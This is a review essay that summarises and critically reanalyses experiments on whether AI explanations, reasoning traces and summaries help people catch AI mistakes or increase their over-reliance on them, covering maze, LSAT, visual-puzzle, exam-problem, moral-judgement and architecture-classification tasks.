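Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. They reject the idea that over-reliance is an unavoidable weakness of human thinking.

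Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose a person earns 50 cents for a right answer to a puzzle, and an AI is right 80% of the time. The person has three options:

- **Accept the AI's answer.** This takes no effort and earns 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents on average.
- **Solve the puzzle alone.** The answer will be right, but the effort costs the equivalent of *s* cents, which leaves 50 − *s*.
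- **Check the explanation.** This costs *c* cents and always reveals a mistake. The person then has to solve the puzzle alone, which happens 20% of the time. The average gain is 50 − *c* − 0.2 × *s*.

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle (*s* = 4, *c* = 3) | 40 | 46 | 46.2 | Check, just ahead of solving |
| Hard puzzle, clear explanation (*s* = 30, *c* = 3) | 40 | 20 | 41 | Check |
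| Hard puzzle, unclear explanation (*s* = 30, *c* = 10) | 40 | 20 | 34 | Accept |
| Hard puzzle, clear explanation, right answer worth only 35 cents | 28 | 5 | 26 | Accept |
| Hard puzzle, clear explanation, AI right 95% of the time | 47.5 | 20 | 45.5 | Accept |

On the easy puzzle, the explanation makes almost no difference because the person would solve it alone. On the hard puzzle, they would accept the AI's answer if they had no explanation, but a clear explanation makes checking the answer worthwhile. If the explanation is unclear or the reward is smaller, accepting the answer without checking is again the better choice.

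The last row matters most for current chatbots. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this person does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. By this reasoning, people will check chatbots less as they improve, unless checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In most versions the explanation was a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50).

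| Comparison | People | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | Lower with the path on hard mazes; no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Lower with the path on medium and hard mazes |
| Five displays on hard mazes, including a path that turned blue after crossing a wall | 286, all but 31 from the earlier experiments | None at all with the blue path, which 15 people saw |
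| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each hard maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

In a final experiment, 76 people could spend part of their bonus on an explanation. They would pay about 17 more credits (out of 100) for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results fit the cost-benefit account well, and one of them also counts against the signal account. People who saw the written directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people who saw no explanation. If the presence of an explanation were enough to persuade people, the directions should have increased over-reliance.

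However, a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it is complete and people can check it without special knowledge. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer contains no error as easy to spot as a path that crosses a wall. The stakes were also low, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the findings extend to serious decisions or to questions without a right answer.

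The account also can't explain how an explanation could increase blind acceptance. In the table above, an explanation only gives people an extra option, so it can only reduce blind acceptance or leave it unchanged. Yet Bansal and colleagues, and later Casolin and colleagues, found that some explanations made people accept more wrong answers than they would have without any. For that to happen, the explanation must also make people think the AI is more likely to be right, as the signal and fluency accounts propose.

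### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Their model example is a maze with a highlighted path. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but a person can quickly check the highlighted path by following it. Similarly, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can quickly confirm the answer.

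Most explanations describe what influenced the AI, which may not be enough to check whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they look like a good reason, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake.

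Even a checkable explanation may cover only part of the question. If an AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest route and shows only that route, the reader can confirm that the route works but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the routes to all three exits to check the claim. Similarly, when a chatbot recommends one course of action and gives reasons only for that one, its user may be able to check those reasons but not whether another option is better.

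To support their claim, they reviewed 29 earlier results and checked whether people and AI together had done better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better without the explanations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. In many of the unsuccessful cases, the AI was also much more accurate than the people, so the two together had little chance of beating the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, counted one of the five successes, a study of a quiz game, as a failure in their paper.

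By the same reasoning, Fok and Weld think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation helps mainly when the reader can use it to confirm the answer, whether or not it is faithful. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of calibrated reliance, which is based on whether the AI was right in each case. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, but the usual definition counts this as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right. This is a fair point about blame, and it applies to the person in the last row of the table above. Counting accepted errors is still useful, though, because they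 affect people even when accepting the AI's answer was sensible.

### Explanations from a language model

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by a chatbot. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, with 20 claims per person. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), both of these, or a two-sided explanation from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

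| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

People who saw explanations were about as accurate (74%) as people who saw passages (73%), and both groups were much more accurate than people who saw only the claims (59%). Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claims. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

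The similar totals depend on how often ChatGPT was right. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. At those rates, explanations would lead to higher overall accuracy than passages if ChatGPT were right more than about 70% of the time.

These results give some support to each of the four accounts. People trusted text that looked convincing, as the signal and fluency accounts predict. They also did better on ChatGPT's mistakes when they had passages they could check, as Fok and Weld would expect, but checking took longer. The results are harder to explain for the group that saw both the passages and the explanation. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, yet when the explanation was wrong they were right only 43% of the time, not significantly better than people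 who saw the explanation alone. Giving people passages to check may not be enough once they have read a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

The experiment had only 16 people per group, and no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as much.

GPT-3.5 was also far weaker than current models, and its mistakes were sometimes easy to see. In about 41% of the cases where people rightly rejected a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer clues when an answer is wrong.

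## Experiments that compare displayed reasoning with an answer alone

Four teams published results in 2026 from experiments that included a group shown only the AI's answer, which Si and colleagues' experiment lacked. Two of the teams tested the reasoning traces and summaries that chatbots now display.

### Summaries and full traces on logic problems

In the largest of these experiments, Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people in the United States solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the law school admission test. One problem quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five other statements was most like it. Participants put each problem to a chatbot, read its reply and submitted their own answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right five times out of ten.

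One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer and a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full trace. The researchers had predicted that both summaries and traces would raise scores.

| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
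| How interesting and exciting the chatbot was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Average time for the whole session | 43 min | 59 min | 51 min |

Summaries did not raise scores. A rough calculation from the published figures puts their effect between a loss of 0.4 problems and a gain of 0.2, which rules out more than a small benefit. People who saw summaries trusted the chatbot more and found it more exciting. They also took 16 minutes longer, partly because they answered extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

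People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Although the researchers had promised a bonus for an exact guess, people's guesses were almost unrelated to their scores. The full-trace group overestimated its scores the most, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group, because it solved fewer problems but guessed no higher than the other groups.

The reasoning also didn't help people tell which of their answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw only the AI's answers were 6.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

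The lower scores in the full-trace group are hard to interpret because this group differed from the others in two further ways. First, it used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full traces. Fernandes and colleagues matched the two models on how many problems they got right, but one model's text may still have been harder to follow or its mistakes more convincing. Second, people in the full-trace group had to press a button to see the final answer after reading the trace. The researchers argue that the button should have helped people by giving them time to form their own view. That is plausible, but anyone who didn't press it had to work out the model's answer from the trace. Neither difference affects the comparison between summaries and answers alone.

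Even that comparison uses total scores, which could hide opposite effects on the problems the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. The scores do set a minimum for error recovery. Participants who saw answers alone averaged 6.18, so even if they accepted all five right answers, they must have corrected an average of 1.18 of the five wrong ones, or 24%. The minimum was 22% with summaries and 9% with full traces. These minimums assume that the chatbot gave participants the same answers it had given the researchers, which may not always be true because participants wrote their own prompts and could keep chatting.

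In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they had relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they had worked out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

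Fernandes and colleagues think that fluent reasoning gives people an inflated opinion of their own work. Their mediation analysis found that reasoning made the chatbot more enjoyable to use, and that people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. The effect through enjoyment was small, adding about a seventh of a problem to people's overestimates. The researchers measured enjoyment after the task, so people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they had done well. They also asked about interest, excitement and novelty rather than fluency, so the fluency explanation remains largely untested.

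They also argue that their results contradict the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which they interpret as predicting that long, effortful explanations reduce over-reliance. But that account predicts less over-reliance only when an explanation makes the answer easy to check, which a long trace does not. The account can't explain why people would do worse with a trace than with no reasoning, but the different model or the button might explain it.

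People who reported in a questionnaire that they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking more while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, which is a reason to be cautious about such questionnaires.

### A very different result on the same test

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used LSAT questions and found that explanations helped a great deal. The study gave 80 people, 20 per group, ten questions each along with ChatGPT-5's answers. Six of the ten answers were right.

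| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's stated probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answers. They scored 24 percentage points higher. Accepting right answers accounted for 16 of those points, and correcting wrong ones accounted for 8. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%.

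Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Fernandes and colleagues' result. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, but a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance, even with 20 people per group. The model is unlikely to explain it either, because both teams used GPT-5 for this comparison.

The type of text seems the best explanation. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write one or two sentences on how each of the four answer options related to the argument, so participants could read about the right option even when the AI had chosen another one. The summaries in the other experiment described how the model had reached its own answer. Fok and Weld had made a similar prediction about choosing between maze exits.

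One result counts against this interpretation. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Those explanations also included text for the alternative options, but people who saw them scored only 55.5%. ChatGPT's text may have been better in other ways. People rated it clearer than the experts' text (4.40 versus 3.70 on a five-point scale).

The answer-only groups were also very different. Cohen and colleagues' group scored below the AI because it rejected more than a third of the right answers. If its members had accepted every answer, their score would have risen from 48.5% to 60%, about half the gain that the explanations produced. Fernandes and colleagues' answer-only group scored well above its AI, at 62% against 50%, so it had nothing to gain from accepting every answer. Its members could also keep questioning the chatbot, which may have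 made that study's groups more alike.

An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so participants in both experiments could in principle check what the AI told them, and the ability to check can't by itself explain why the results differ. But comparing four short comments takes less work than following a line of reasoning and then considering the other options without help. The two results are compatible if short comments on every option help people and summaries of the model's reasoning don't. Testing this would require giving both kinds of text to similar people, using the same model and questions.

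### Explanations of visual puzzles

The title of Cohen and colleagues' paper comes mainly from their two other experiments, in which explanations did little to improve accuracy. In both, participants chose which of eight options completed a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing.

In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, which mark the parts of the image that influenced the AI. No group took a third look without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from more time to think.

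In the other experiment, five groups of 20 people each solved ten puzzles. The AI's answers were right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Puzzle only | 24.6% |
| AI's answer alone | 53.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% |
| Answer and written explanation | 57.0% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 60.5% |

People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The explanation group still solved slightly more puzzles than the answer-only group, so they must have accepted more of the AI's right answers. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with older systems.

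However, the groups saw answers from different AIs. The group given written explanations saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the group given probabilities saw answers from DCNet, an image-processing network. The answer-only group saw five answers from each. The researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones. The low rate of error recovery may therefore reflect harder puzzles, or mistakes by Claude that were harder to correct.

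Cohen and colleagues believe that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are verbal, whereas people have to translate words into shapes to use written explanations on visual puzzles. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the models and in how the researchers produced the explanations. Cohen and colleagues also claim in their abstract that fluent explanations "systematically" raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, but explanations raised accuracy by 24 points in their LSAT experiment.

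### Right and wrong answers to problems people cannot solve

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation of a problem but not solve it themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. One problem was an integral that requires a symmetry trick and two rounds of integration by parts. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

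All groups saw answers from the same model, and people who saw a full trace saw the answer with it. The experiment therefore avoided both problems with Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group, although it was much smaller.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
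| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". The table doesn't support this for traces. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The claim fits one-sided arguments better, since they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4.

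The abstract also says that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations, and it was larger in every group that saw an explanation than in the answer-only group. People who saw summaries, for example, accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. The paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in its results false trust was highest in the answer-only group.

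The differences are also too uncertain to rank the explanations. The main text reports no significance tests, but each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, which is enough for a rough calculation. The increase in right answers accepted with traces has a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 percentage points. With two-sided explanations, people accepted about seven fewer wrong answers, and the interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7. For both types of explanation, the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest because each person made several of the judgements. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that traces help people, and it does not show that traces mislead them.

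For the two-sided explanations, the researchers asked DeepSeek V3 for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. In the integral example, R1's answer was right, and V3's case against it listed mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying the symmetry trick or getting a sign wrong, with no claim that R1 had made any of them. Such a list gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't help them find an actual error.

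Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong answers by 11, compared with one-sided arguments. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off, which makes it more believable, though both experiments were small. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they correctly judged 47% of answers with no explanation, 51% with one-sided arguments, 57% with summaries or two-sided explanations, and 59% with traces. On problems they said they already knew, they correctly judged 80% with no explanation but 62% with two-sided explanations. There were few such problems, so the drop could easily be chance. A list of objections may also have made people doubt things they knew.

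Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the traces, even though V3 had written the one-sided arguments from just the question and R1's answer, without any information about how R1 had reached it.

People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged answers correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A confusing trace may be a useful warning if a model writes less clearly when its reasoning goes wrong. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

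### Persuasive wording

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. They showed 320 participants facts about real people, along with predictions from GPT-4o. Half the participants judged whether a student had passed a class, from details such as study time, absences and the parents' education. The other half judged whether someone earned above a certain income. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

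Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations. The increase was clearest with neutral explanations, weaker with persuasive ones and not significant with extremely persuasive ones. GPT-4o had used exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, which may have put people off.

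Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so its results are more tentative. The increase in reliance came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow the AI. This finding matches the claim in Palod and colleagues' abstract better than their own results for traces do.

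The task may be the reason, since study habits and family background do not settle whether a student passed, so no explanation could have let participants verify the prediction. An explanation in this task could only make the facts sound more or less convincing, whereas a reader can check a step in a mathematical trace, at least in principle. Feedback after every judgement did not solve the problem, although Bansal and colleagues thought feedback might have helped people on one of their tasks.

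People also took longer to decide when the explanations were extremely persuasive. The researchers started timing only after the text had finished appearing, so the measured time excludes most of the reading.

### Longer explanations

Long explanations can make people more confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that these models answered correctly between 50% and 63% of the time, and most participants didn't know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions on their own.

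People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The experiment had no answer-only group, so it shows the effect of lengthening an explanation but not the effect of having one.

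Steyvers and colleagues also measured the models' confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter compared with the other letters. Chatbot users don't normally see this number. When the researchers changed the explanations to sound less sure when the probability was lower, people made better estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their ordinary explanations left out.

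The effect of length does not clearly extend to reasoning traces. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the chatbot about equally whether they saw full traces or short summaries. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 64.5% of all answers with full traces and 58.5% with summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. Raw traces are often repetitive and full of second thoughts. In the trace for the integral, the model checked several times whether the symmetry trick was valid, even after confirming that it was. More text may make an answer more convincing only if it is still easy to read.

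### Different ways of setting out the reasoning

The layout of the reasoning might also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 present reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats. They kept only the questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six. They then put a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the texts, showed the texts to 50 people and asked them to find the error.

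| Format | People who liked it best | Errors located | False alarms on correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the question | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |

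The remaining five people had no favourite. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. People located far fewer errors in the plan format than in plain steps. The evidence on preference is thin, though, since only two more people chose the plan than chose plain steps.

The results for the series of smaller questions are more favourable than the paper suggests. In the final survey, more people chose this format than any other as the best for locating errors. Lim and colleagues contrast that opinion with the format's false alarm rate, the highest of the six. But people also located 90.5% of the errors in this format, so their opinion was not far wrong. The false alarm rates are also based on very few responses, since 7.7% and 20.8% would result from 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

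The researchers also did not test all the formats in the same way. On the factual questions, they put errors only into the template and the series of smaller questions, because the other formats were harder to edit cleanly. A direct answer also contains little reasoning in which to find an error.

Participants in this experiment found plain step-by-step reasoning easiest to understand and said they would rely on it most. It was also the format they could check best. Their overall favourite was a different format, in which they missed more than 40% of the errors.

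## Experiments that put errors into the reasoning

When a model gets an answer wrong by itself, its reasoning may be longer or vaguer than the reasoning behind its right answers, or the question may be harder. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a known error into a copy of sound reasoning and randomly assigning people to read one version or the other. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups then comes from the error. Lim and colleagues planted errors like this, but they asked people to look for them, which few chatbot users do.

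Researchers can record whether readers notice the error, whether they accept the answer, and what they can do later without the AI. The acceptance rate means little unless researchers also know whether the answer was correct, because noticing a false step may lead a reader to reject a correct answer.

### Errors in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited about 800 Americans and gave each of them a single case to judge. The case consisted of a photograph, a short description of an everyday situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict such as "Morally wrong". GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. Half the verdicts agreed with the label in the dataset that the cases came from, which the researchers treat as the majority view and not as the truth. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three faults:

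- **Omission:** it skipped a premise or a step that the conclusion needed.
- **Contradiction:** it denied something it had stated earlier, or reached a conclusion that its own steps did not support.
- **Hallucination:** it invented a detail that was not in the photograph or the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

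| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Right | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Sound | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Wrong | Hallucination | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

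When the verdict was right, 69% of participants failed to report an omission, and nearly half failed to report a contradiction or an invented detail. They had been told that they would have to say whether they had found an error, so people reading a chatbot's reasoning in ordinary use probably miss more.

People reported errors in the reasoning much more often when the verdict was wrong. This seems to be mainly because a wrong verdict made them readier to report an error, even when the reasoning was sound. Only 4% of people reported an error in sound reasoning when the verdict was right, compared with 27% when it was wrong. Relative to these false-alarm rates, a contradiction raised the share of people reporting an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. Invented details raised it by 47 and 51 points, and omissions by 27 and 21. People were therefore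 about equally good at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning in both cases. Park and colleagues instead take the difference in reported errors as a sign that people examine the reasoning less when they agree with the verdict.

Some of the 27% may have been right, because an argument that reaches a verdict most people reject may well have a weak premise even if nobody planted one.

The researchers also rely on correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82. Reporting an error correlated at −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Agreeing with a verdict may make people read less carefully, but noticing an error may equally make them agree less, and people who are sceptical of AI may both report more errors and agree less. The planted errors also produce part of the overall correlation between reporting an error and agreement, since they raise error reports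 and lower agreement. Among people who read correct verdicts, that correlation was only −0.15, which would account for about 2% of the variation in agreement.

Comparisons between rows of the table are better evidence of cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. When the verdict was right, a contradiction in the reasoning lowered agreement by 1.2 points and trust by 1.4, so readers did not ignore the reasoning. But the verdict mattered more. People trusted a system that reached a right verdict by flawed reasoning (3.0 to 3.7) more than one that reached a wrong verdict by sound reasoning (2.0). Rating a system mainly by its verdict is sensible if you can judge the verdict yourself, as most adults can in everyday moral situations. It doesn't help people who ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

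Omissions were the hardest fault to notice, perhaps because they add no false statement to the text, and they may also be the most common. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check the reasoning of six models on 200 cases. It found omissions in 36% to 42% of the texts from the closed commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now old. How many of these omissions were faults is debatable, since every explanation leaves something out. The researchers acknowledge that some readers may have found a missing step too obvious to mention.

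### Right answers with false reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a chatbot six factual questions and decide whether to accept each answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the chatbot correctly said that it is not. In the sound version, the reasoning placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic. In the flawed version, the reasoning first placed Miami in California, then said that the city nevertheless lies on the Atlantic, and reached the same answer.

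People accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound reasoning and 86% of those that came with flawed reasoning. In the Miami example, the answer was right despite the flawed reasoning, so accepting it was not over-reliance. The same seems to be true of the whole experiment. Sun and colleagues don't say outright that every answer was right, but their method implies it, because they wrote two versions of the reasoning for each question but took a single answer from a fact-checking dataset. If so, the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. It measured how often people rejected right answers, which rose from 6% to 14% when the reasoning was flawed.

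This also limits what we can conclude from the high acceptance rate. Someone who knows where Miami is doesn't need the reasoning, and may have seen the false step and accepted the answer anyway. At least some participants noticed when the reasoning conflicted with the answer. One wrote that "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else", and became more wary as a result.

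Sun and colleagues also state that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning would have, but they had no group without reasoning for comparison. The closest was a group that had to click a button to see the reasoning. That group accepted 88% of answers, about the same as the group that saw the reasoning immediately (89%). The group that saw it after a short delay accepted 95%, but the differences between the three groups were not significant.

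*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked without AI, one saw only the AI's advice, and two saw the advice with an explanation of up to three sentences written by GPT-4o. The advice was always right, but one of the last two groups saw false explanations. For example, the AI might correctly label a building Art Nouveau but justify the label with features of another style. The researchers chose features that people could not rule out just by looking at the picture.

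The advice was always right, so anyone who saw it and made a mistake had rejected good advice. People made mistakes on 7.5% of buildings when they saw correct explanations, 12.1% when they saw advice alone and 14.0% when they saw false explanations. Only the difference between correct and false explanations was significant.

In both experiments, people rejected about 14% of right answers when the reasoning was false, roughly twice the share they rejected when it was sound. A false explanation of a right answer therefore does some immediate harm by leading some people to reject good advice. Most people still accept the right answer, but with a bad reason for it.

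### What people learn from false explanations

A bad reason can do harm later, when the person faces a new case without the AI. To test this, Spitzer and colleagues had people classify six buildings on their own, then twelve with the AI's help, then six more on their own. Each group had 40 people.

| | No AI | Advice alone | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during the task with help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
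| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change from before the task, in points | −2.9 | +13.8 | +13.7 | +11.2 |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that false explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. People who had seen false explanations scored 9 points lower afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Most of it also seems to have existed from the start. The group that saw false explanations improved by 11.2 points and the other group by 13.7, so they were already almost 7 points apart before the AI helped them.

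The researchers also point to the drop in accuracy once the help ended, which was 23 points after false explanations and 10 points in the group that had never had AI. But people with AI help had scored well largely because they could copy right answers, so their scores were bound to fall whatever they had learned. The drop was just as large after advice without explanations.

There is better evidence that false explanations affected what people understood. At the end of the experiment, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions against correct ones. Its scores agreed well with two human graders' scores. People who had seen false explanations scored 8 points lower than people who had seen only the advice, which was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). They did not score significantly lower than people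 who had seen correct explanations or people who had worked without AI.

The false explanations seem to have kept people from learning some of what they would otherwise have learned from correctly labelled buildings, but did not clearly make them worse at the task itself. A person could presumably learn to recognise Art Deco buildings from examples while remembering a false rule about them.

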